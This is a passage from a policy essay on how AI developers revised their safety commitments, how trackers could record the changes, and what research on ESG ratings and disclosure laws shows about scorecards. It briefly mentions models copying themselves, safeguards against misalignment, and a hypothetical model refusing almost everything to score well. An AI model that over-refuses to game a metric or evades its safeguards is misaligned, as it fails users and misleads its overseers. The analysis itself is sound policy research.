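At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January.

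The delay has had some visible effects on Anthropic's work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted that they would make up for some of the lost time.

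A tracker that compared only the wording of policies would have recorded a retreat in February and missed this delay. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay for safety without a rule that forces it to. But six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause the 2023 pledge implied, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a general halt. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but this promise has no threshold, test or deadline that an outsider could check.

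### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic was not the first leading company to make its safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both done so in 2025.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only models rated "high" risk or below after safeguards "can be developed further" (December 2023) | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (April 2025) |
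| Google DeepMind | It would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready (May 2024) | Its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" (February 2025) |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. An outsider could at least check whether it made the announcement. Google DeepMind's sentence is broader because it covers the framework's protocols generally and specifies no event that would trigger a change.

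The order of these revisions gives some support to Anthropic's account. Before it dropped its unilateral pledge in February 2026, two of its main rivals had reserved the right to do less if others did less. The order also shows how such clauses can reinforce each other, because once several companies have them, each can cite the others as justification.

Meta's case is different because its first framework, published in February 2025, already qualified its security promise. Meta would protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could satisfy that condition by deciding that better security cost too much. A tracker that only compares versions will miss promises that were weak from the start.

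Companies can also keep the wording of a commitment and dispute what it requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for hacking abilities. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the coding model's rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework, and lists the release as an example of evading the rules. OpenAI both wrote the framework and interprets it, so no neutral body can settle such a disagreement.

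### The charge of moving goalposts

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes.

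Axios observed that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, but the changes in wording are public. A more serious weakness is that the institute's summary groups the four companies together without showing the old and new wording side by side, even though the revisions differ in size and in the conditions attached.

The companies have given three main reasons for changing their frameworks, and each is credible for some revisions.

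Competition is the main reason behind Anthropic's version 3.0 and the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It explains why a company might not want to stop alone, but not why it promised to stop when it already had competitors.

Companies may revise their policies because they have learned more. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 the company believed that the capability level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, so it made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. Companies should be able to correct such mistakes. But if learning were the only cause of revisions, some would probably make pause pledges firmer, and none of the changes described here did.

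Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research several times and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also found that testing models every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A company is best placed to know when a rule doesn't work, but it also benefits from concluding that an inconvenient one doesn't. Outsiders can better judge whether a rule is unworkable if the company describes the problem before the rule binds it.

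Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support a pause under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that these statements would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. The statements don't specify what would start or end the pause, or who would decide. A tracker should record them as policy proposals because no company has promised to do anything yet.

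### How to record a changed promise

Many of the 2020 climate targets could disappear unnoticed because nobody kept a public list of old promises. AI safety promises are easier to track because companies' frameworks are public. METR's *Published company policies* keeps every version of Anthropic's policy with its date, and The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes and alleged violations.

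A useful record of a revision needs at least five items:

- **Archived text.** The tracker should save the old and new wording itself, since a company can delete a page.
- **Date.** It should note when the company announced the change and when it took effect. Anthropic's rules allow both to happen on the same day, which gives outsiders no time to object.
- **Direction.** It should say whether each part of the promise became stricter, looser or just clearer. One revision can do all three.
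- **Reason.** It should give the company's explanation and keep it separate from the tracker's own opinion.
- **Whether the old promise was due.** It should establish whether the deadline had passed or the trigger had occurred when the company changed the rule.

The last item matters most when judging a revision, because a company may be correcting a mistake if it changes a rule long before the rule applies, but it is excusing itself if it changes the rule after breaking it.

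Anthropic disclosed a small example of the second kind. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months in version 2.0. Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk, which is plausible. A tracker should still mark the original promise as due and missed, and record the new limit separately.

The timing of a change to a commitment can be revealing even when the company breaks no rule. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users rather than from a few employees who might steal a model. Readers would want to know about the timing whether or not that argument is right.

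#### An example: Anthropic's version 3.0

The same method gives this record for the end of the pause pledge.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old promise | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (version 2.2, May 2025) |
| New promise | To delay only in certain competitive situations, with industry-wide safety recommendations that Anthropic will not commit to following alone (version 3.0) |
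| Date | Announced and effective on 24 February 2026 |
| Direction | Looser on pausing; stricter on reporting, because of the new risk reports and safety goals |
| Reason given | A careful company that paused alone could leave less careful ones to set the pace |
| Was the old promise due? | No, by Anthropic's own assessment. Two weeks earlier it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant AI research threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out |
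| Later events | In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its revised AI research threshold, and it voluntarily delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

The entry on whether the promise was due needs the most care. Crossing the threshold that Anthropic assessed in February would have required the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, and it published a report of that kind anyway. So there is no evidence that it dropped the pledge to escape a pause that was already due. But it dropped the pledge two weeks after admitting that its assessments were becoming more subjective, which suggests that the old rules were getting closer to constraining it.

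Anthropic could make such records easier to compile by publishing a marked-up comparison for version 3.0, its largest revision, as it does for most of its smaller ones. Without one, readers have to compare two long documents with different structures to find out what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes part of this comparison.

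Anthropic's archive of safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, is a better model. It preserves the original text of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed, along with the target date and outcome. One goal, set in February 2026 and due by January 2027, was to build an internal method that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reported that it completed this on 6 October. The company judged its own success, but it had set the comparison in advance, so an outside reviewer with access to the data could check the result.

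#### Scoring a promise that no longer exists

Trackers also have to decide how replaced promises affect a company's score. Suppose a company has made ten promises. It has kept four, broken one, and replaced three with weaker ones before they were due. The other two are not yet due.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore replaced promises | 4 kept out of 5 | 80% |
| Count replaced promises as not kept | 4 kept out of 8 | 50% |

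The first method rewards a company for dropping promises it expects to break, while the second penalises it for correcting a bad rule and might lead it to keep an outdated one. A tracker can avoid choosing between them by publishing the number of promises in each category: four kept, one broken, three weakened and two pending. If the tracker must give a single score, it could leave out revisions that an outside reviewer considers at least as protective as the original and count the others as not kept.

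The tracker also needs to record where each promise appears. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in documents separate from its voluntary policy, so a commitment could move between them, or disappear from one while a weaker version remains in the other.

Trackers can record some recent promises from the start. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a leading model, during which it will not use the model for research that makes the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. A tracker could record the 14-day figure now and ask, for each new model, when training ended and when Anthropic began using the model for that research. Only the company or an evaluator working inside it could supply those dates.

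In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators' arrival but argued that neither company was fully keeping its promise, because both were protecting their intellectual property. For instance, METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the design of Anthropic's models. Many ordinary employees may not see it either, so whether Anthropic has kept its promise depends on which employees it meant.

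## Whether being scored changes what companies do

Even a complete record of what companies promised and did would not show whether being scored changed their behavior. To find out, researchers have to estimate what scored companies would have done without the scoring. They have tried this for toxic pollution and carbon emissions, with conflicting results. There appears to be no controlled study of AI companies.

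### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose a charity starts to grade one group of manufacturers on their emissions and does not grade a second group. The table gives invented figures for each group's average emissions, in thousands of tonnes.

| | Year before the first grades | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored companies | 100 | 80 | -20% |
| Unscored companies | 50 | 45 | -10% |

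The scored companies cut emissions by 20%, from 100 to 80, while the unscored companies cut theirs by 10%, from 50 to 45, without being graded. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which leaves an effect of 10 percentage points. Comparing only final-year emissions could make scoring look harmful, because the scored companies are larger and emitted more from the start. Looking only at the scored companies would credit the charity with the whole 20% cut.

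That answer is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the grades. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups had similar trends in earlier years. They also need to know how companies were chosen for scoring, because the usual methods can make the trends differ.

Because companies choose whether to commit, comparing those that do with those that don't could credit a scheme with cuts that companies would have made anyway. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025) found that companies that made climate commitments through CDP or the SBTi already had lower emissions than others when they committed, and then cut them further. The effect on the total emissions of all companies, including those that made no commitment, was small. In their 2021 draft, which used data from 2005 to 2019, they also reported that the companies with the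 most to cut were the least likely to commit.

In other cases, outsiders pick the companies. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses companies to act on climate change, began with the 100 largest corporate emitters. Many of them make steel or sell oil and gas, so they would probably cut emissions more slowly than software companies with or without the coalition. Comparing them with the whole stock market could therefore make the coalition look ineffective. But if investors pick companies they expect to cooperate, the same comparison could make the coalition look more effective than it is.

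### Companies that were rated without asking

Ratings by KLD, an American agency that rated companies for socially minded investors, let researchers avoid much of this problem. From 1991 KLD rated mainly large companies. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies on a broad index of US shares, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. Companies couldn't apply or refuse to be rated, and KLD chose them by their place on the index, not their environmental record.

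Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to test whether ratings change conduct. In an earlier version of the paper, *Shamed and Able* (2007), they followed 653 small and mid-sized companies from 1999 to 2004 and compared those that KLD began to rate with those it still did not rate. KLD's environmental rating listed seven possible strengths, such as recycling, and seven possible concerns, such as hazardous waste. The researchers called a company's first rating poor if it had at least one concern and no strengths.

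| Outcome after a poor first rating | Difference from unrated companies |
|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals, all companies | 47% lower |
| Penalties for breaking environmental laws, all companies | 43% lower |
| Toxic chemicals, companies that were dirtier than their industry's median | 52% lower |
| Toxic chemicals, companies that were cleaner than their industry's median | No significant difference |

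"Dirtier" here means more pounds of toxic chemicals per dollar of revenue before the ratings began. Chatterji and Toffel expected these companies to respond most because they still had cheap improvements to make. A company that has already fixed its leaks may need an expensive new process to improve further.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers worked with logarithms, and their estimate of -0.64 converts to a 47% cut because e to the power of -0.64 is 0.53. Since zero has no logarithm, they first added one pound to every company's total. On this scale, a company that goes from 1,000 pounds to zero counts ten times as much as one that goes from a million pounds to 500,000. A few small polluters that stopped using a chemical, or used too little to have to report it, could therefore strongly influence the average. The data on penalties don't have this problem and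 show an effect in the same direction.

The expansion also determined only which companies were rated, while a poor rating depended on the company's own record. A company with an unusually dirty year was more likely to get a poor rating, and its emissions would probably have fallen afterwards even if KLD had not rated it. The groups' emissions relative to sales had changed at similar rates between 1999 and 2000, which is reassuring, but one year is a short time to establish a trend.

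Investors had put more than $10 billion into funds based on KLD's ratings. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over labour and environmental practices in developing countries, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. The sale was small for Coca-Cola, but a smaller company might have found one of that size harder to ignore.

### When a company's rivals are rated

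A scorecard might also influence a company by rating its rivals. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied the same KLD expansion, using data on 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. They identified each company's rivals by comparing product descriptions in official filings, then calculated the share of those rivals that KLD rated.

On average, a company's toxic emissions were about 6.6% lower for each additional percentage point of its rivals that were rated. That estimate seems too large to take literally, since it implies that a rise of ten percentage points would roughly halve a company's emissions. Sharkey and Bromley also added one pound to the emissions figures before taking logarithms, so small polluters may have influenced their result too. They allowed for a steady downward trend and for falling emissions among rivals, but other events of those years,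 such as the 2001 recession, may still have affected the result.

Rated companies cut their emissions more as KLD rated more of their rivals. Unrated companies generally did not respond, except in heavily regulated industries such as mining, chemicals and oil refining, where they did cut emissions. Companies with poor ratings responded to rated rivals only where regulation was heavy or competition was strong.

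Sharkey and Bromley suggest that an unrated company might respond to ratings because it expects to be rated soon, copies what its rivals have learned, or absorbs new standards through a trade association. These influences would also affect the comparison groups that other researchers use, so subtracting those groups' changes would understate the effect of the ratings.

### When investors and customers ask for data

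CDP's records also let researchers study what happens when investors and customers ask companies for data. In *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal examined more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries between 2003 and 2020. Companies were more likely to answer CDP's request when more of their shares were owned by investors that supported it. The companies that answered went on to have lower carbon emissions.

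Investors also seem to have used the answers, as they were more likely to raise environmental issues with the highest emitters, and held fewer of their shares, after those companies disclosed. Cohen and colleagues still found the fall in emissions when they compared companies that started disclosing with similar ones that did not. However, companies choose when to start disclosing, and managers who have just approved a plan to cut emissions have more reason to start. The evidence that investors' demands increase disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure reduces emissions.

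Customers can put more direct pressure on a company than most investors can. Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains*, studied a CDP programme in which large buyers ask their suppliers for emissions data. Buyers joined in different years, and Deng compared suppliers in the five years before and after their first customer joined. These suppliers' Scope 1 emissions fell by 8% relative to other suppliers in one comparison, and by 6.9% in another that used a different matching method.

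Other results fit the idea that customers caused the cuts. The effect was stronger where suppliers had little bargaining power, where their customers had high emissions, and where environmental law was strict. Suppliers whose customers had joined also won more new customers afterwards. When Deng looked only at the three years on either side of the starting date, the effect was no longer significant, which suggests that suppliers took time to respond.

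Deng could not see which suppliers received a request and generally assumed that buyers had asked their 100 most important ones. If many of those suppliers received no request, the true effect on those that did may be larger than 8%. But the data could also exaggerate the effect, because the data provider estimates emissions for companies that don't publish them. If a request leads a supplier to start reporting, its reported figure replaces the estimate, and its emissions can appear to fall even if they haven't.

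This programme also differs from a public scorecard because only customers see the answers to its special supplier questions, and suppliers can keep their other answers private too. The results are therefore better evidence for the effect of customer requests than for the effect of public shaming.

### An investor coalition that raised targets but not performance

Members of Climate Action 100+ ask companies to disclose more about climate risk and set stronger targets. By 2023 the group had more than 700 members, which together managed about $68 trillion. Since 2021 it has published a benchmark that rates the companies on its list. In 2021 The Economist found that these companies had improved their disclosure and targets more than others had.

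Hastreiter (2025), in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, tested whether the coalition had caused the improvement by comparing the companies it targeted with other large emitters in the same industries. Hastreiter also separated the original 100 companies, which the coalition chose purely by emissions, from 61 that it added in 2018 without publishing a clear rule for choosing them.

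| Outcome | Effect on the whole list | Original 100 | 61 later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate content in annual reports | None found | None found | None found |
| Emissions per unit of output | None found | None found | None found |
| Targets for 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Targets for 2035 | Stronger | None found | Stronger |
| Targets for 2050 | Stronger | Weak evidence of an effect | Much stronger |

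Hastreiter estimated the effect on emissions at zero, with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely. Poor data do not explain this result, because the study measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel, and included Scope 3 emissions where they mattered most.

The coalition's effect on targets came mainly from the 61 companies investors had picked by hand. In interviews, investors described choosing the right company as part of the "art of engagement". They may have chosen companies that would respond to pressure, or companies that were about to set stronger targets anyway, and the data can't separate these explanations. The coalition also had no effect on 2025 targets, which is a concern because distant cuts are easier to promise.

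Hastreiter discloses working for the research centre that supplies data to the coalition. This affiliation is unlikely to explain a result that is unflattering to the coalition.

The study is weaker evidence about public scoring than about investor pressure. The benchmark began in 2021 and the emissions data ended in 2022, so companies had very little time to react. The coalition didn't explicitly ask for lower emissions until 2023. More importantly, the comparison companies came from the same research centre's list, and the centre publishes assessments of them too. Hastreiter therefore tested what the coalition added for companies that outsiders were already assessing. Many of the companies in the KLD study, by contrast, had no previous environmental rating from KLD.

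### Better scores without lower emissions

*Climate change disclosure ratings* (Bui, Chelli and Houqe, 2021) covers 1,848 yearly observations of companies that CDP graded between 2011 and 2015. Companies with poor grades improved their disclosure scores in later years but did not reduce their emissions intensity. This fits Callery's finding that companies put effort into whatever earns CDP points.

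All the companies in this study had answered CDP's questionnaire, so there is no unscored comparison group. Some of the improvement in scores may reflect companies recovering from a bad year. But that would not make emissions less likely to fall, so the contrast between the two outcomes is still informative. The researchers also found that companies with high published emissions intensity tended to improve more afterwards than those with lower intensity. Publishing a company's emissions may put more useful pressure on it than grading its questionnaire answers.

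Coen, Herman and Pegram (2023), in *Market Masquerades?*, counted how many of 18 climate initiatives and practices each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies had adopted from 2011 to 2021. Ten were outside schemes, including CDP and the SBTi, and eight were internal measures, such as charging departments for their carbon emissions. Adopting more of them did not generally improve Scope 1 emissions per pound of sales, even up to five years later, but Scope 2 emissions did improve.

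Renewable energy certificates and cleaner power grids may explain that difference. The number of initiatives per company rose over the same years, and the researchers' model did not control for changes that affected every company in a given year. The improvement in Scope 2 may therefore have little to do with the initiatives. The lack of improvement in Scope 1 is also weaker evidence than Hastreiter's, since revenue can change with oil prices even when a company's operations stay the same.

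### When a good rating leads to worse performance

Most scorecards praise some companies and criticise others, and praise can have the opposite of its intended effect. In the early 1990s, KLD gave a positive rating to companies that donated at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. Its founders hoped this would encourage other companies to give more.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies with the positive rating cut their giving by about a quarter, from more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies without it did not respond to the ratings. The two groups' giving had differed for many years before the ratings, so the fall was probably not just a return to normal after a generous year.

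The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money. Financial analysts and large investors did eventually penalise companies with favourable ratings. KLD's ratings thus seem to have led polluters to clean up but discouraged donors, because investors at the time disliked large donations.

Investors may now reward companies for making climate promises. A study in Management Science found that announcing a voluntary carbon goal raised a company's value by about $490 million on average, according to UConn Today's *UConn Business Researchers Discover Voluntary Corporate Climate Goals Are Viewed Favorably*. Jiang and colleagues found no such reaction to 2020 targets, so the reward may depend on the period or the companies.

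### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of pressure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Toffel | Public ratings | Toxic chemicals and legal penalties | Both fell after poor ratings |
| Sharkey and Bromley | Ratings of rivals | Toxic chemicals | Fell, mostly at rated companies |
| Cohen and colleagues | Investors asking for data | Carbon emissions | Fell after disclosure |
| Deng | Customers asking for data | Scope 1 emissions | Fell by 7% to 8% |
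| Hastreiter | Investor coalition | Emissions per unit of output | No effect found |
| Bui and colleagues | CDP grades | Disclosure scores and emissions intensity | Only the scores improved |
| Coen and colleagues | Membership of initiatives and internal measures | Emissions per pound of sales | Only Scope 2 improved |

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Companies improve their disclosure scores more readily than their emissions, because giving better answers costs less than cleaning up factories. The two KLD studies used stronger evidence, namely data on toxic chemicals and penalties for breaking environmental laws. Companies supply the chemical data themselves, but the law requires it and the government can fine them for breaking the reporting rules. Regulators impose the environmental penalties. But data quality can't fully explain the different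 findings, since Deng found an effect using partly estimated data and Hastreiter found none using unusually careful measurements.

The effect of a score also depends on who uses it. A customer can end a contract, and Deng found larger effects where suppliers had less bargaining power. An investor who owns a small share of an oil company has much less influence, and in Hastreiter's study even the combined size of the coalition's holdings made no clear difference. Regulation seems to strengthen the effect of a rating, perhaps because a company with a bad reputation expects more attention from inspectors.

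The cost of improving probably explains the most. In the main KLD study, the rating agency and the data were the same for every company, yet only the dirtier ones responded. Many ways to reduce toxic waste are cheap. Sharkey and Bromley describe an electrical equipment company that cut its copper emissions by measuring its wire more accurately, and an electronics company that cut its lead emissions by changing its solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. A steelmaker has few cheap ways to cut carbon, because deep cuts may require replacing its furnaces.

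If this is right, scorecards can speed up changes that cost little but are unlikely, on their own, to make a company accept a large loss. A scorecard for AI companies would then do more to encourage a bug bounty than to make a company hold back a profitable model.

### What is known about AI scorecards

Wan and colleagues describe the Foundation Model Transparency Index as a way to shape AI companies as well as measure them. That is a reasonable hope, but they compare scored companies with one another, not with unscored ones. Wang and colleagues reviewed several earlier attempts to score AI companies and found that all were limited by how little outsiders can see of companies' internal practices. This limited visibility also makes it hard to tell whether a score has changed anything.

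The closest precedent is Ranking Digital Rights, an older scorecard that compares large internet and telecoms companies on their published commitments to privacy and free expression. New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights* describes two changes that companies made after the researchers had finished collecting data for one edition. Microsoft published its first report on requests to restrict content. Facebook, which had lost points for being unclear about which services its report on government requests covered, clarified that the report included services such as Instagram and WhatsApp.

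Facebook's change fits the idea that the company was responding to its score, since the change corrected the exact fault that had lost it points. The change also took very little effort. It told readers which services the figures covered, but didn't require Facebook to handle any government request differently.

In an article for HIIG, a German internet research institute, Lisa Gutermuth reported that 17 of the 22 companies ranked in the 2018 edition had made meaningful improvements since the 2017 edition. But the count includes no unranked companies for comparison, so new privacy laws or public scandals, rather than the ranking, could have led these companies to rewrite their policies.

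Campaigners also used the index. *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020) describes how the campaign group Access Now wrote to all 24 ranked companies in October 2019 and asked each for one improvement. If a company then made the change, a researcher would have to decide whether the ranking, the letter or both had caused it. Ranking Digital Rights says nearly every company it ranks has engaged with it, changed its policies or both. That claim would be more informative if it separated the companies that changed a policy from those that only engaged with the organization.

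Later results show that companies can also reverse their progress. Kalkine Media's *2025 Ranking Digital Rights Index shows stagnation from Big Tech* reports that X, formerly Twitter, had the largest fall in the index's history after Elon Musk bought it. A new owner who doesn't care about the ranking can undo years of improvement, even while the ranking continues. Two companies had also stopped publishing data on how they enforce their advertising rules.

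The evidence from AI companies is thinner. The same trackers followed xAI and Mistral, but xAI eventually published a full safety framework, while Mistral still had none by the summer of 2026. Meta began answering the AI Safety Index survey in the same edition in which xAI stopped. These cases are too few and too mixed to show what effect the scorecards had.

The AI Safety Index has added companies over time, as KLD did, but its expansion is far less useful to researchers because it has added only three, and its indicators and reviewers have also changed.

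### A test that could be run

Scorecard publishers could produce better evidence by adding companies in random order. Many AI developers are not on any major safety scorecard, and no research team could grade them all at once. Choosing the order by lottery would be fair, and neither companies volunteering nor publishers hand-picking them would distort the results.

| Part of the test | How it could work |
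|---|---|
| Companies | 120 developers that have released an AI model in the past year and that no major safety scorecard covers |
| Treated group | 60 companies that the lottery selects, whose grades appear publicly every year |
| Comparison group | The other 60, which the researchers assess from public information without contacting them or publishing grades until the test ends |
| Main outcome | The share of dangerous requests that each company's latest public model refuses, on tests that the company has not seen |
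| Second outcome | How long the company takes to fix flaws that outsiders report |
| Timing | One measurement before the first grades appear, then one a year for two years |

The researchers should measure outcomes instead of grading what companies publish. They should also measure how often models refuse harmless requests, because otherwise a company could score well by making its model refuse almost everything.

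Suppose the treated companies' models refuse 50% of dangerous requests at the start and 70% after two years, while the comparison group's go from 50% to 62%. The effect is 8 percentage points. If individual companies' changes typically vary by about 20 points, the standard error with 60 companies in each group is about 3.7 points, so a result of 8 would be fairly convincing. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 10 points.

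The same design would fail for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. With five in one group and four in the other, the effect would have to be nearly 40 points to be detected. The companies are also already on several scorecards, and they watch one another closely enough that a grade for OpenAI could change what Anthropic does.

For these companies, researchers could randomise the questions instead. They would write 20 pairs of similar questions, such as whether a company publishes the results of testing whether its AI models can help with biological weapons, and whether it does the same for cyberattacks. They would randomly choose one question from each pair for the public scorecard and record the answers to the other privately, after depositing the full list with an outsider so that nobody could alter it later.

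| | Before | After two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions with a "yes" | 45% | 65% | +20 points |
| Private questions with a "yes" | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

In this invented result, scoring a question raises the share of "yes" answers by 10 percentage points. Each company is compared with itself, so a new law or a change of chief executive should affect scored and unscored questions about equally. Existing scorecards could supply some of the questions. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives companies scores from 0% to 77% for how fully they commit to sharing test results. The test would also need a question about whether the companies then shared those results.

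The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If a company moved staff from cyberattack reports to biological weapons reports because only the latter earned points, the gap would overstate the benefit. The gap would understate the benefit if a poor grade led the company to publish everything, because both shares would rise. Neither version of the test would detect a scorecard's influence on legislators, because a new law would apply to scored and unscored companies alike.

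## What changes when disclosure is required by law

Some legislatures no longer rely on reputation and now require companies to report. These "mandatory disclosure" laws vary widely, and each may contain any of four legal steps. The table applies each step to an imaginary drinks company that used 100 tonnes of virgin plastic last year.

| Legal step | What the company must do | What it may still do |
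|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | State its plastic use every year | Pick a flattering definition or starting year |
| Required format | Use the same definitions and units as every other company | Take little care over figures that nobody checks |
| Liability for false statements | Pay a fine if it reports 80 tonnes | Use 120 tonnes next year and say so |
| Duty to reach a result | Cut its use by 20% by 2030 or pay a fine | Choose the cheapest way to make the cut |

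Scorecards try to achieve the first two steps through public pressure. No charity can impose the other two.

### The UK's carbon reporting rule

Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. The rule does not require any company to emit less, but directors can be fined for recklessness or for failing to take reasonable steps to comply.

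Emissions still fell after Britain's disclosure rule took effect. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared 24 companies covered by the rule with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. They used the verified figures that factories and refineries must submit to the EU carbon market's register, and traced 729 sites to their owners. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Their emissions relative to the cost of goods sold fell by about 13%, so lower production doesn't explain the result.

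The rule had no significant effect on gross margins, the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods, but the cuts were probably too small to show up there. The median British company in the study emitted about 47,000 tonnes a year at these sites and had sales of about $19 billion. An 8% cut is roughly 3,700 tonnes, which would cost less than €400,000 even at €100 a tonne, a price Downar and colleagues call extremely high. The finding is therefore weak evidence about companies that could cut emissions only by replacing a furnace.

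The size of the effect is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. Anyone could already look up the individual sites in the EU register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies took part in CDP. The rule put a single total in a document that investors read and made directors answerable for it. These changes arrived together, so the study cannot show which of them mattered.

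All 24 companies were also in one country, where other events could have affected them. The same regulation introduced reporting on human rights, diversity and wider environmental matters. The researchers left out power stations because Britain raised the carbon price for electricity producers in the same year. They also measured only Scope 1 emissions in Europe, so a company that closed its own generator and bought electricity instead would have appeared to reduce its emissions.

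#### Companies that already disclosed

Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, addresses part of this problem by studying British companies that had published their emissions before the law required it. After the rule, their emissions fell by 11.8% relative to voluntary disclosers outside the UK. Grewal found similar results when comparing them with private British companies, which the rule did not cover, so a purely British event is a less likely explanation unless it affected only listed companies. The study uses self-reported figures, which are weaker evidence than the carbon market's verified data, but Grewal checked that the figures were comparable before and after the rule.

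It is not obvious why a law should change a company that already does what the law requires. Grewal found evidence for two reasons.

One explanation is that the law gave these companies new rivals to be compared with. A company might have the third-lowest emissions of ten that disclose. If the law then forces 20 more to report and 12 of them are cleaner, the company falls to 15th of 30, even though its emissions have not changed. Companies whose ranking worsened in this way made larger cuts afterwards, especially if they saw their emissions as a risk to their reputation.

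Companies also seem to have taken the rule as a warning of carbon taxes or stricter regulation. Those in high-emitting industries, which would have the most to lose, cut their emissions more.

A voluntary scorecard cannot easily reproduce either effect. If cleaner companies don't take part, the participants never learn that they are behind. In plastics, companies with 80% of the packaging market report nothing to the Global Commitment. A disclosure law may also achieve less where companies don't expect tougher rules to follow.

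### Why targets disappeared more often under disclosure laws

The study of 2020 climate targets seems to suggest the opposite. Jiang and colleagues divided the 1,041 companies by whether each company's country required environmental disclosure.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Disclosure mandatory | Disclosure not mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 425 (57%) | 208 (71%) |
| Failed | 69 (9%) | 19 (7%) |
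| Disappeared | 256 (34%) | 64 (22%) |
| Total | 750 | 291 |

Countries with carbon pricing also had lower rates of achievement and more disappearances than countries without it.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Companies in stricter countries may be under more pressure to meet their targets, which makes quietly dropping a target less damaging for them than missing it. Or companies elsewhere may report success less reliably, in which case the 71% is too high. The researchers tested neither explanation. The comparison also does not adjust for other differences between the countries, such as how many of their companies are in high-emitting industries, where targets disappeared more often.

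These results are consistent with the British ones because the UK rule required companies to publish their emissions, but not whether they had met old targets. A company could therefore cut its emissions, report them accurately and still stop mentioning a target it expected to miss. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to list every public target until its deadline and then report the result.

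### Climate and packaging law in December 2026

| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
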